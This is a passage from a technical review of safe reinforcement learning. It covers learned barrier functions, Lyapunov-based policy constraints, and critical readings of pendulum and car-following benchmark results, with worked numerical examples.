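If h falls from 1 to 0.7 in one step and η is 0.2, the transition adds an error of 0.1. Some methods collect the transitions by running the current policy and then retrain h and the policy together.

Methods that learn from demonstrations often have no examples of unsafe states. Guerrier and colleagues describe one that defines the region outside the demonstrations as unsafe. Another builds h from a Gaussian process so that h is positive where safe data are plentiful and negative where they are scarce. A robot with a laser scanner can classify the points around it as safe or unsafe and fit h to the boundary between them.

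Other methods start with an imperfect safe set and improve it. Some take a cautious, handwritten barrier function and train a network to add an increment that enlarges its safe set. Others take a set that is too large to be forward invariant and shrink it towards one that is. The function α can also be learned. In one method, a reinforcement learning policy adjusts α to make the filter stricter or more permissive. This addresses a common problem with filters. If an obstacle lies directly between a robot and its goal, the filter may cancel the whole proposed movement and leave the robot stuck.

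A training loss of zero shows only that h satisfies the conditions at the sampled points. Checking a grid of states quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, since 50 values for each of six variables give more than 15 billion points. A verifier instead searches the whole region mathematically for a state that violates the conditions. Any counterexample is added to the training data, and training and verification repeat until the verifier finds none. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* puts the usual limit of such loops at about 12 state variables. To raise this limit, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses a technique that bounds a network's output over a whole region of inputs at once.

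The review gives a practical limit of 20 to 30 state variables for filters with hand-designed barrier functions and cites RL-CBF as an example. The largest RL-CBF test had ten state variables, a position and a velocity for each of five cars. The review also suggests that neural barrier and Lyapunov functions have worked with 50 to 100 variables, but without a complete check at that size.

A learned barrier function h can't protect the system until it has been trained, and the examples of unsafe states have to come from a simulator, earlier recordings or real accidents. Unlike RL-CBF, a method that learns h together with the policy therefore can't guarantee that the first episode will be safe. If h is pre-trained, the guarantee depends on whether the simulator or recordings included the situations the robot meets.

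## Using Lyapunov functions in the policy update

Control engineers have long used Lyapunov functions to show that a system settles down, whereas barrier functions keep a system inside a region. Safe reinforcement learning has used Lyapunov functions to keep a policy's total cost within a budget and, separately, to make the controlled system return to a target.

### The energy of a damped pendulum

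Take a pendulum that hangs from its hinge without a motor, with a mass of 1 kg at the end of a light 1 m rod. If φ is the angle from the lowest point and gravity is about 10 m/s², its energy in joules is

V = ½ φ̇² + 10 (1 − cos φ).

This is zero when the pendulum hangs still and positive otherwise. With a friction coefficient b, the equation of motion is φ̈ = −10 sin φ − b φ̇. Differentiating V and substituting gives

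dV/dt = −b φ̇²

so the energy never rises. It stops falling for an instant at the end of each swing, but the pendulum can't stay there, so the energy keeps falling until the pendulum hangs still. The only exception is a pendulum balanced exactly upside down.

A pendulum released at rest from 1 radian has 4.6 joules of energy, and we can tell without solving for its motion that it will never swing further than 1 radian to either side. Lyapunov functions are attractive for reinforcement learning because they let us use a condition on each state separately to establish something about the whole future.

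### A budget condition at every state

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) applied this to the cost budget of a CMDP. Their function L gives every state an upper limit on expected future cost. With discounting, a policy π satisfies the Lyapunov condition if, in every state s,

C(s) + γ E[ L(s′) ] ≤ L(s), with a drawn from π

and if L(s₀) ≤ d in the starting state s₀. Applying the condition repeatedly, first to s₀, then to the next state and so on, gives

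L(s₀) ≥ E[ C(s₀) + γ C(s₁) + γ² C(s₂) + … ] = J_C(π).

Every policy that satisfies the condition is therefore within budget.

To construct L, the method needs a baseline policy π_B that is already within budget. The baseline's own expected future cost is a valid L, but it leaves the unused part of the budget unused, because a new policy could then never cost more than the baseline in any state. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance ε to the cost of each step. If ε is the same everywhere, its largest permitted value is

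ε = (1−γ)(d − J_C(π_B)).

With a budget of 10, a baseline cost of 6 and γ = 0.99, ε is 0.04. The Lyapunov condition then simplifies to

E[ A_C(s,a) ] ≤ ε in every state, with a drawn from π

where A_C is the baseline's cost advantage. This is linear in the action probabilities, so with a finite number of actions the best permitted choice in each state is the solution of a small linear programme.

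CPO limits the same quantity only on average over states. It would therefore accept the change in the earlier CPO example, which made a hard push slightly more likely when the pendulum leaned right, because the predicted extra cost of 0.4 is well within the remaining allowance of 4. The Lyapunov condition rules the change out because the average advantage in those states is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, which exceeds the limit of 0.04, and lower values in other states can't offset it. Because the limit applies in every state, the guarantee doesn't depend on which states the new policy visits. If the average advantage is at most 0.04 everywhere, the total cost can rise by at most 0.04/(1−0.99) = 4.

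Besides a constant allowance, Chow and colleagues look for the allowance with the largest sum over all states. The solution puts all of it on the state that the baseline visits least, which gives the policy freedom where it will rarely use it.

After each update, the new policy becomes the next baseline. With exact values, every policy in the sequence stays within budget and the return never falls, though the sequence may not reach the best policy. A theorem guarantees that a suitable L permits an optimal policy, provided that the baseline is close to it. For episodes of up to 200 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and 5 units of spare budget, the theorem requires the total variation distance between the two policies to be at most about 0.00006 in every state. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to check, and rely on the repeated updates to get near the optimum in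 practice.

They tested the method on a 25 × 25 grid, where a simulated vehicle had to reach a destination while passing through obstacles at most five times on average. One move in twenty went in a random direction. Given the grid's transition probabilities, the Lyapunov version of policy iteration stayed within the limit at every obstacle density and achieved good returns. Earlier methods that also guaranteed safety barely improved on their cautious starting policy, while the Lagrangian method began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser.

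The learning versions, which weren't given the probabilities, started from a randomised policy instead of a safe one. Chow and colleagues report that once these versions found a safe policy, all later policies were safe. This supports the claim about preserving safety, but the experiments didn't test learning that is safe from the first episode, which is the case the theory covers.

### Projecting the weights or the action

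A robot with continuous states must satisfy infinitely many conditions, one per state. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) offers two ways to avoid this problem, and both work with either PPO or DDPG.

The first, θ-projection, applies the condition to the policy's weights θ. It treats the expected cost as linear in the weights and replaces the separate conditions with their average over sampled states. This gives the constraint that CPO uses, so CPO without its line search is a special case. Averaging makes the problem solvable, but it removes the property that distinguished the Lyapunov condition from CPO, since a policy can again satisfy the constraint despite a large rise in cost in one state if the rises elsewhere are small.

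The second, a-projection, keeps a condition for each state by adding a final layer to the policy network. If the network proposes the action u(s) and the baseline would take u_B(s), the layer outputs the action a nearest to u that satisfies

g(s)ᵀ (a − u_B(s)) ≤ ε

where g is the gradient of the cost critic with respect to the action. With a single constraint, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the paper, gives a solution that in its simplest form is

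a = u − λg, with λ = max(0, ( gᵀ(u − u_B) − ε ) / gᵀg ).

Suppose the baseline torque is 0.5, the network proposes 1.5, and each extra newton metre adds 0.4 to the expected cost. With ε = 0.04, λ is (0.4 − 0.04)/0.16 = 2.25, and the executed torque is 1.5 − 2.25 × 0.4 = 0.6. The layer resembles a barrier-function filter but uses a learned critic instead of equations of motion, so it offers little protection until the critic has learned which actions raise the expected cost.

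If an update still takes the policy over budget, the method can switch to steps that only reduce cost, as CPO does. It can also aim for a slightly smaller budget to leave a margin.

### Results in simulation and in an office

The 2019 experiments used a running robot with a speed limit and the Circle and Gather tasks from the original CPO paper, with ten seeds each. The Lyapunov methods soon brought the cost below its limit, while the Lagrangian method tended to hover around it. In Point-Circle, the DDPG version of the Lagrangian method earned much higher returns but violated the constraint more often. The a-projection often learned faster than the θ-projection, with fewer violations. The DDPG versions usually learned faster than the PPO versions, but the PPO versions controlled the cost better, probably because they didn't reuse data from older policies.

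The limits were lenient. The running robot could exceed its speed limit in 50 of 200 steps. In Point-Gather, the limit was two bombs per episode for PPO and four for DDPG, compared with 0.1 in the original CPO experiments. Chow and colleagues also chose the best settings for each algorithm from a search, so the curves show performance after tuning. The "CPO" in the comparison was their own PPO version of the θ-projection, without CPO's line search, so the results don't show how the a-projection compares with CPO as Achiam and colleagues ran it.

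In a harder test, a simulated robot had to cross an office using laser distance readings, with a limit on the total force of its collisions. The limit was meant to let it brush against a wall but not ram one. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal more often than the Lagrangian method, in both the training office and a much larger one. But every method, including the Lyapunov ones, finished training with an average total collision force above the limit. Chow and colleagues blame critic errors, the randomness of the task and a limit that may have been too strict.

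They then ran the a-projection policy on a real 150 kg Fetch robot in an office with people walking about. Over 500 metres the robot avoided people and obstacles, and it sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. It also wobbled in a way it hadn't in simulation. They tested no other method on the real robot, so this shows that the policy transferred from simulation, but not that the Lyapunov layer was the reason.

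Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, replace the projection with a penalty. Their algorithm, LBPO, also starts from a safe policy and uses the same constant allowance ε. If an action would raise the expected cost by u compared with the baseline, the penalty is proportional to −log(1 − u/ε). With ε = 0.04, this factor is 0.69 for a rise of 0.02 and 2.3 for a rise of 0.036, and it grows without limit as the rise approaches 0.04. A weight on the penalty sets how cautious the policy is. (The "barrier" in the name is this logarithm, which is unrelated to control barrier functions.)

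Sikchi and colleagues reported fewer violations during training than earlier methods, with competitive returns. They also found that CPO and the DDPG version of Chow and colleagues' method were safe mostly because they backtracked from bad steps, and much less because of the projection. This weakens the case that the Lyapunov condition caused the 2019 results, since almost any algorithm could add a similar backtracking rule.

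### A critic that must decrease

The older use of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning concerns stability. Chow and colleagues trace it to Perkins and Barto (2002). Han, Zhang and colleagues brought it to modern actor-critic learning in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee* (2020). Their method, Lyapunov Actor-Critic (LAC), builds on SAC.

In LAC, the cost c measures the distance from a target, for example the squared angle of a pendulum from upright. It has nothing to do with glassware. The critic L estimates the discounted sum of future costs, and it also serves as the Lyapunov function. To make that valid, L must lie between two fixed positive multiples of c, and it must fall on average over the states that the policy visits:

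E[ L(s′) − L(s) ] ≤ −α₃ E[ c(s) ]

where α₃ is a positive constant. Summing this over a run cancels every L except the first and the last. Since L is never negative, the expected total cost is at most L(s₀)/α₃. If L(s₀) = 40 and α₃ = 0.1, the total never exceeds 400, however long the run, so the average cost per step tends to zero. This is the sense in which LAC claims stability, and *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) describes the result as stability in mean cost with high probability.

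The constant α₃ sets how fast the system has to approach the target. For an exact critic, L(s) = c(s) + γE[L(s′)], and substituting this into the condition gives

E[ L(s) ] ≤ (1 − γα₃)/(1 − γ) · E[ c(s) ].

With γ = 0.99 and α₃ = 0.1, expected future costs can be at most 90 times the present cost on average. They would be 100 times the present cost for a pendulum stuck at a constant distance from the target, so the policy has to make some progress. With α₃ = 1, the ratio can be at most 1, so the pendulum would have to reach the target in a single step. The constraint is therefore impossible to satisfy if α₃ is too high and has almost no effect if α₃ is very low.

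A multiplier λ enforces the condition much as it enforces a cost budget. The actor minimises an entropy term plus

λ · ( L(s′) − L(s) + α₃ c(s) )

and λ rises when the average of the expression in brackets is positive. Suppose c is 2 and L falls from 12 to 11.5. With α₃ = 0.1 the required fall is 0.2, so the condition holds. With α₃ = 0.5 the required fall is 1, and λ goes up. *Battery Model Calibration with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which applied LAC to a tracking problem, describes the multipliers as balancing entropy against stability. The actor's objective has no separate term for return, so once the condition holds and λ shrinks, there is little left to push the policy towards the target any faster. This makes the choice of α₃ unusually important. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) describes a later variant that adjusts two parameters of its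 stability condition during training.

Han and colleagues compared LAC with SAC on simulated robots and on a model of a gene network that had to follow a reference signal. They claimed that LAC performed comparably to SAC and that its policies were better at returning to the target after a push or a change in the system's parameters. A later attempt to reproduce LAC gives reason for some caution about these claims.

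### A stable system can still hit the glass

A stable system returns to its target, but it can pass through an unsafe state on the way. For example, a pendulum is released at rest from 1 radian to the left of its lowest point, and a wine glass stands 0.5 radians to the right. Suppose that without the glass, friction would let the pendulum reach 0.7 radians on the right before it swung back and eventually settled. Its energy would fall throughout, from 4.6 joules to 2.4 at the end of the first swing, so the motion satisfies the Lyapunov condition even though the pendulum would hit the glass and break it.

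A system can also satisfy its constraints without being stable. A frictionless pendulum that swings 0.4 radians to each side never touches the glass, but it never settles. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* counts both stability and constraint satisfaction as part of safety, which is reasonable for a survey but makes it easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

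A Lyapunov function can establish safety if the starting energy is low enough. The pendulum needs 1.2 joules to reach the glass at 0.5 radians, so it can't get there if it starts with less. But this argument holds only if the energy never rises, and LAC requires only an average decrease. If L falls by 1 in each of nine transitions and rises by 5 in the tenth, it still falls by 0.4 on average, but the pendulum may hit the glass during the tenth transition.

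Chow and colleagues' condition applies to the glass only if the designer assigns a cost to hitting it. Even then, it limits the expected cost, so it allows occasional collisions unless the budget is zero.

### When the certificate is a neural network

Chow and colleagues' method and LBPO must start with a cost function, a budget and a safe policy. The safe policy may be the hardest of these to get on a new robot. LAC doesn't need one, but it needs a known target, a cost that grows with distance from the target, and a value for α₃. None of these learning methods needs a nominal model. LAC's guarantee covers only the policy that finally satisfies the decrease condition, not the earlier policies in training.

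The budget method multiplies critic errors by 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, if the cost critic underestimates the average advantage by 0.1 in every state, the true total cost can exceed the budget by 0.1/(1−0.99) = 10. In the example with a budget of 10, the true cost could therefore be twice the limit, even though the condition appears to hold in every state. The a-projection adds another error by treating the critic as linear in the action, which is least accurate for large corrections. Chow and colleagues state in the 2020 version that their algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee", because they don't account for function approximation errors.

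In LAC, an error in the critic can produce an apparent decrease where the system has made no progress. The actor is trained to choose actions that lower the critic's output, so it tends to favor places where the critic is too optimistic. Sampling can check the decrease condition only in the states it covers, and a strong push may take the system outside them. *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (2021) learns a Lyapunov critic from sampled trajectories alongside PPO. It certifies stability by sampling, using a theory of "almost Lyapunov" functions that allows the decrease to fail in small regions. This standard is more realistic for a neural network, but weaker.

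Researchers are still working on this approach, and *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026) applies it to balancing a pole on a cart. According to the review, the open problem for Lyapunov methods is still whether certificates remain valid under function approximation and when the data differ from the training data.

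## The pendulum and car-following tests

Cheng and colleagues tested RL-CBF on two simulated problems, balancing a pendulum and driving one car in a line of five. Other researchers have since used versions of both. The equations are simple enough that readers can work out by hand how much room each task leaves the controller, which helps them judge a report of zero violations.

### What the motor can do at one radian

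The pendulum comes from OpenAI's Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. With primes for the next step, Cheng and colleagues give its motion as

θ̇′ = θ̇ + (15 sin θ + 3u) × 0.05
θ′ = θ + 0.05 θ̇′

where θ is the angle from upright and u the torque. The 15 stands for 3g/2l and the 3 for 3/(ml²), with a mass and length of 1. Hamilton (2020), in *A Brief Look into How Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods Compare*, who later re-ran the test, lists the other constants: gravity g is 10 and a step lasts 0.05 seconds. The reward is the same as Gymnasium's. The RL-CBF paper prints it without the minus sign, which would reward the pendulum for falling over, so this is almost certainly a misprint.

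The safe set is every angle between −1 and 1 radian. To hold the pendulum still at angle θ, the motor needs a torque of 5 sin θ to cancel gravity. At one radian this is 4.2, more than twice Gym's standard limit of 2. Cheng and colleagues raised the limit to 15, so their motor can hold the pendulum at any angle.

Speed matters too. At the edge of the safe set, the pendulum stays inside only if one action removes all of its outward speed. The largest outward speed for which this is possible is

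(3u − 15 sin θ) × 0.05

with u as the maximum torque.

| Setting | Edge of safe set | Maximum torque | Torque to hold at the edge | Largest outward speed at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-CBF | 1 radian | 15 | 4.2 | 1.6 rad/s |
| Same safe set, Gym's torque | 1 radian | 2 | 4.2 | none |
| Hamilton's re-run | 15 degrees | 2 | 1.3 | 0.11 rad/s |

In the middle row, the formula gives −0.33, so the pendulum would already have to be moving inwards at 0.33 rad/s to stay inside the safe set for one more step. It would have to be moving inwards at about 2 rad/s to get back to an angle where the motor can hold it. A safe set of one radian therefore makes little sense with Gym's standard torque.

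Even 1.6 rad/s is slow for this pendulum, which passes one radian at about 3.7 rad/s when it falls from upright without any torque. The filter therefore has to start braking well before that angle. Whether it does depends on the barrier function h, but the paper gives neither the function's coefficients nor the value of η, the fraction of h that the system may lose per step. The general form h = pᵀs + q allows a barrier on the angle alone, such as h = 1 − θ, or one that also includes the speed.

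When only the angle is constrained, a small η is enough to keep the required slowing within the motor's limits. At η = 0.2, an upright pendulum may move 0.2 radians in one step, which is a speed of 4 rad/s. The limit for the next step is 3.2 rad/s, so the motor has to slow the pendulum by 0.8 rad/s, and it can slow it by up to 2.1 rad/s. At η = 0.5, a pendulum at 0.5 radians may move outwards at 5 rad/s and then has to slow to 2.5 rad/s in one step. The motor can slow it by only 1.7 rad/s there, so the filter would have to use its slack.

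A barrier that includes the speed avoids much of this difficulty. With h = 1 − θ − 0.1 θ̇, for example, the pendulum may move outward at up to 1 rad/s when it is at 0.9 radians. The motor can stop the pendulum from any point on the edge of the permitted set, where h = 0, if the outward speed is no more than about 6.5 rad/s.

### RL-CBF against TRPO and DDPG

Cheng and colleagues trained TRPO and DDPG controllers, each with and without the filter. The filtered versions never left the safe set and soon came close to the best possible return. The unfiltered versions sometimes found equally good controllers, but more slowly, and they went far outside the safe set while learning.

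Under the first filtered policy, the pendulum moved to the edge of the safe set and stayed there, because the filter made only the smallest correction needed to keep it inside. The motor could hold the pendulum at that angle because it can supply the required torque of 4.2. Under the last filtered policy, the pendulum quickly returned to upright and the filter made no corrections.

The violations by TRPO and DDPG are less informative. Neither algorithm had a cost, a budget or any other sign that one radian was a limit, so they could not have learned to stay within it. The test shows that a filter is safer than no protection, but doesn't compare the filter with CPO or a Lagrange multiplier. Cheng and colleagues also don't state how many seeds they used, although they attribute some of TRPO's results to the choice of seed.

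The filter's nominal model sets the pendulum's mass and length 40% too high, which gives an acceleration of 10.7 sin θ + 1.09u. The model therefore underestimates the effect of gravity and greatly underestimates that of the motor. At the edge, holding the pendulum takes a torque of 8.2 according to the model, but 4.2 is enough. A filter that relies on this model therefore pushes the pendulum inwards harder than necessary, which is safe. Further inside, the error is riskier because outward pushes are also stronger than the model predicts.

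An error in the opposite direction would have been a harder test. If the model's mass and length were both 0.6, the calculated holding torque at the edge would be 1.5. The pendulum would then accelerate outwards at about 8 rad/s², and RL-CBF could not use data to correct this during the first episode, because it does not fit its Gaussian process until that episode ends. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a poor model can be good enough, but only for one kind of poor model and a very strong motor.

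### Learning the barrier without a violation

Luo and Ma (2022) address a harder version of the problem in *Learning Barrier Certificates*. Their algorithm, CRABS, is given neither the equations of motion nor a barrier function. It starts with a safe policy that earns little reward and has to improve it without any violations.

They argue that methods such as CPO can't achieve this, because these methods learn what is unsafe from the costs of unsafe episodes. They report that such methods needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories on the simple pendulum. That figure applies only to the methods they tested, and another method that learns from costs might need fewer if, for example, its designer defined a cost that starts to rise well before the limit. But the figure gives an idea of how many failures one would have to accept on a machine with only two state variables.

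CRABS learns three things in turn: a model of the motion, a barrier function h and the policy. The barrier function has the form

h(s) = 1 − log(1 + e^(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s)

where f is a neural network, s₀ the starting state and B a handwritten function that is close to 0 in typical safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. Whatever the network's weights, h is about 0.31 at the start and negative in every unsafe state. Training only has to ensure that the policy never moves from a state with h ≥ 0 to one with h < 0. To do this, CRABS searches for the states where the policy comes closest to breaking the rule, or breaks it by most, and changes the weights to correct them.

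The predictions come from several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. A next state counts as safe only if h is non-negative for every network's prediction. When it explores, CRABS samples several variations of the policy's action and executes one that passes this test. If none does, it executes the policy's own action. An extra term in the training loss encourages the certified region to grow, because the policy couldn't find better behaviour if the region never grew.

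Luo and Ma designed four tasks, three of which reward the policy for going close to the limit.

| Task | System | Safe set | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | pendulum | angle within ±1.5 radians | −θ² |
| Tilt | pendulum | angle within ±1.5 radians | −(θ + 0.41)² |
| Move | pole on a cart | angle within ±0.2 radians, cart within ±0.9 | x², where x is the cart's position |
| Swing | pole on a cart | angle within ±1.5 radians, cart within ±0.9 | θ² |

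The 0.41 in Tilt is the largest angle, in radians, at which the motor can hold the pendulum still. With a torque limit of 2, solving 5 sin θ = 2 gives θ = 0.4115. A pendulum at rest at 0.5 radians is inside the safe set, but the motor can't stop it from falling out. Luo and Ma call such states irrecoverable. With RL-CBF's torque limit of 15, no state at rest is irrecoverable, so the pendulum in Tilt is the stricter test even though its safe set is wider. The best policy in Tilt has to hold the pendulum exactly at the angle where the irrecoverable states begin.

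The tests compared CRABS with SAC, CPO and two methods that train on earlier data, Recovery RL and SQRL. Like CRABS, SAC and CPO started from a safe policy. Recovery RL and SQRL received 40,000 steps of recorded data from safe and unsafe episodes, and their violation totals exclude those in the recordings. Each algorithm ran four times on each task.

CRABS had no violations in any run, while every other method had many. CRABS also learned faster at the beginning and reached reasonable returns on all four tasks, although SAC earned the highest returns on Move and Swing. CPO learned slowly and didn't reach reasonable returns. With some seeds it found a safe policy and then rarely violated the limit, but with others it kept violating the limit until training ended.

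Zero violations in four runs doesn't rule out a high violation rate. If each run had a 53% chance of containing a violation, four clean runs would still occur about 5% of the time. Treating the four tasks as alike gives 16 clean runs, and the corresponding chance per run is about 17%. Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee. They acknowledge that the agreement of several networks is only a heuristic for how wrong the model might be, and that learning an accurate enough model becomes much harder with more state variables. Their tasks have two to four state variables.

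Another experiment replaced the learned barrier with a handwritten one. This version earned low returns and had many violations. Luo and Ma think this may be partly because the policy sometimes couldn't find an action that kept the system inside the handwritten set. RL-CBF had no violations, but it also had approximate equations of motion and a much stronger motor, so the two results are compatible. Together they show how much a handwritten barrier can depend on both.

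### Five cars in a line

In the car-following task, five cars drive in single file on a straight road, and the policy controls the acceleration of the fourth. Each car's speed v changes at a rate of a − 0.1v, where a is the driver's acceleration and 0.1v is drag. The policy receives the position, speed and acceleration of the other four cars. Gaussian noise disturbs the accelerations.

The reward subtracts v × a whenever the fourth car accelerates, as a measure of fuel use. It also subtracts 500 divided by the gap for any gap of 3 m or less, in front or behind. At 2.5 m this penalty is 200 per step, as much as the fuel penalty for accelerating at 6.7 m/s² while driving at 30 m/s. The 3 m limit is therefore soft, and a policy can break it if it gains enough reward elsewhere. The filter enforces a hard limit of 2 m on both gaps.

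The fifth car makes the task harder than ordinary car following. It has a target speed of 30 m/s and brakes when it comes within 12 m of the third car, but it doesn't react to the fourth car, which drives between them. The fourth car therefore can't avoid a collision just by braking, because if it leaves a large gap in front, the fifth car may hit it from behind.

Some of the printed equations are odd. Cars 2 and 3 brake in proportion to the gap in front when it is 6 m or less, so they brake harder at 6 m than at 1 m. The leading car's acceleration is given as 30 − 10 sin(0.2t), which is never below 20 m/s² and would take the car towards 300 m/s. This is probably a misprint, and the formula may be meant to give the car's speed.

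The filter's model leaves out drag, which slows a car travelling at 30 m/s by 3 m/s². Because it leaves out drag for every car, most of the error cancels when it predicts the gap between two cars. If their speeds differ by 5 m/s, the predicted relative acceleration is wrong by only 0.5 m/s². The model makes larger errors about the other drivers. It assumes that they brake 10% less for a given gap than they do, so the third car can brake 10 m/s² harder than predicted when it is 5 m behind the second.

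These errors should be weighed against the strength of the brakes. The paper lists acceleration limits of ±100, about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds. At that limit, a car closing at 10 m/s needs only half a metre to match the speed of the car ahead, compared with more than 6 m at a realistic 8 m/s². As with the pendulum, the controller has so much force available that it can satisfy a simple barrier more easily than it could on a real machine.

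### Collisions, returns and a policy that didn't learn

Cheng and colleagues report no violations of the 2 m limit with either filtered algorithm. Without the filter, TRPO and DDPG had collisions in almost all trials, even late in training. TRPO with the filter learned faster and reached higher returns than plain TRPO, although plain TRPO found a comparable controller in some runs.

The reward may have contributed to the collisions. The simulated cars can pass through one another, and plain DDPG had large negative gaps throughout training. As printed, the penalty depends on the absolute value of 500 divided by the gap, so it falls again once a car has driven through the one in front. The penalty is 167 per step at a gap of 3 m, but 5 at −100 m. As in the pendulum test, the unfiltered algorithms had no hard limit, so they could reduce their penalty by driving through another car and continuing.

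Neither version of DDPG found a good policy. The filtered version started with high returns that later fell. Cheng and colleagues attribute the high early returns to a few trials in which the car behind happened to slow down, so the fourth car could cruise without using fuel. In most trials, a cruising car has to accelerate hard at the last moment to escape the car behind.

This failure is useful evidence for the safety claim because the filter prevented violations even though the policy drove badly. The filter's protection therefore didn't depend on successful learning. The task provides much less evidence about fuel efficiency.

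### A rounder barrier for the same road

SAC-RCBF's version of the task keeps the five cars but changes their physics and the reward. Emam and colleagues removed drag and made every car except the fourth accelerate 10% more strongly than the model predicts. The model of the fourth car, which is the controlled one, was therefore exact. The leading car accelerates by 10 sin(0.2t), the minimum distance is 3.5, and the reward is minus the square of the fourth car's acceleration.

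If there were no other cars, a policy would maximize this reward by never accelerating. The filter forces it to move out of the way, sometimes abruptly. This makes the task a good test of whether a policy can learn to anticipate its filter, but not of whether it can drive well more broadly.

Emam and colleagues compared two versions of SAC-RCBF, with and without simulated experience from the learned model, against two simpler designs that used SAC and the same kind of filter but didn't differentiate through it. One of these designs added RL-CBF's second network, which learns to predict the filter's corrections. Over ten seeds, both versions of SAC-RCBF needed far fewer episodes than the simpler designs to reach a given return. The design without the second network failed to learn a meaningful policy in several runs.

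All the methods used the robust barrier and none had a violation, so the experiment doesn't show which design is safer. It also doesn't compare SAC-RCBF with Cheng and colleagues' original RL-CBF, which used a different barrier and different learning algorithms.

The difference was smaller in a second task, in which a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among round obstacles while an unknown disturbance imitated a slope. All four designs learned good policies, and the version of SAC-RCBF without simulated experience was only slightly faster than the simpler designs. Emam and colleagues attribute this to the round obstacles, near which the filter's corrections change smoothly. In the car-following task, the corrections can change suddenly, which is harder to learn if the algorithm treats them as part of the environment.

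The trained policies were also tested in 200 new obstacle layouts. The modular version, which leaves the filter out when it estimates future reward, reached the goal in 63% of them, compared with 17% for ordinary SAC-RCBF and 21% for the simpler design. A policy trained without obstacles or a filter did best, at 81%. On a simulated two-dimensional quadcopter, the modular version completed 69% of the layouts, ordinary SAC-RCBF 52%, the simpler design 34% and the policy trained without constraints 87%. For these robots, training around one set of obstacles made the policy worse in new layouts, even though the filter could handle the new obstacles without retraining.

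### Keeping the gap with a stated probability

Car following has also been used to test methods that limit the probability of breaking a constraint instead of trying to rule it out. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2020) uses only two cars. The controlled car can brake at up to 4 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s², which is close to normal driving. Random changes in the front car's position shift the gap by about 0.1 m per step. An action changes the controlled car's speed one step later and the gap one step after that, so the car has to allow for disturbances in advance.

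The reward is 0.2 times the car's speed minus 0.05 times the gap, so the policy does best by driving fast and close to the car ahead. The constraint requires the gap to stay above 2 m for 80 steps, or 8 seconds, with a probability of at least 90% or 99.9%.

Earlier methods instead limited the expected number of steps in breach, which is often stricter than necessary. If a car that comes too close usually stays there for ten steps, a limit of 0.1 steps per episode allows a breach in only one episode out of a hundred, while a requirement that 90% of episodes be safe would allow ten. The policy then has to be safe in 99% of episodes, so it drives further back than the designer asked.

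The proposed algorithm, chance-constrained actor-critic (CCAC), simulates 8,192 episodes with the current policy and calculates the fraction that are safe. If that fraction is too low, it adds a penalty proportional to the shortfall. Once enough episodes are safe, the penalty disappears and training improves only the reward.

The comparison included a primal-dual method with the stricter limit, two fixed penalties, and two methods from control engineering. One of these, stochastic model predictive control, uses a model of the disturbances to plan ahead at every step. The other, an action filter, corrects the output of a policy trained without constraints. The table gives the percentage of safe episodes and the discounted return for both requirements.

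| Method | 90% required: safe | Return | 99.9% required: safe | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 90.28% | 50.17 | 99.88% | 44.04 |
| Primal-dual | 99.72% | 31.84 | 99.43% | 29.89 |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 0.18% | 196.10 | 0.18% | 196.10 |
| Fixed penalty of 20 | 100.00% | 43.07 | 100.00% | 43.07 |
| Predictive control | 99.41% | 43.50 | 99.95% | 42.15 |
| Action filter | 91.84% | 42.67 | 91.89% | 42.65 |

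At 90%, CCAC used almost all the permitted risk and achieved a clearly higher return than the other methods that met the requirement. The primal-dual method was much safer than required, which lowered its return. The two fixed penalties show how narrow the useful range of weights can be. Hardly any episode was safe with a weight of 10, and every episode was safe with a weight of 20.

At the 99.9% requirement, CCAC's advantage nearly disappears. A fixed penalty of 20 met the requirement and earned only 2% less reward than CCAC, which fell 0.02 percentage points short. With 8,192 test episodes, the standard error would be about 0.04 points, so that shortfall could be chance. A designer who needs very high safety on this task would give up little reward by trying a few fixed penalties in simulation. Testing penalties this way is possible only because the simulator takes little compute and its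 equations are exact.

Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced CCAC's penalty with a multiplier that has proportional and integral terms, like the PID multipliers of Stooke and colleagues but without the derivative term. They noticed a problem specific to strict probability requirements. A policy can fall far short of a 99.9% requirement but can exceed it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

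After ten updates with a shortfall of 0.5, the integral term has accumulated 5. Even a perfectly safe policy then reduces it by only 0.001 per update, so it takes 5,000 updates to return to zero. Meanwhile, training puts too much weight on safety. With a requirement of 90%, removing the same total would take only 50 updates.

The separated proportional-integral Lagrangian method, SPIL, stops adding to the integral while the shortfall is large and adds to it at a reduced rate while the shortfall is moderate. Meanwhile, the proportional term provides the penalty. SPIL must also calculate how changing the policy's weights affects the probability of a safe episode. A count of safe and unsafe episodes has no useful gradient, so SPIL replaces the sharp limit at 2 m with a steep but smooth curve and differentiates through the car's equations.

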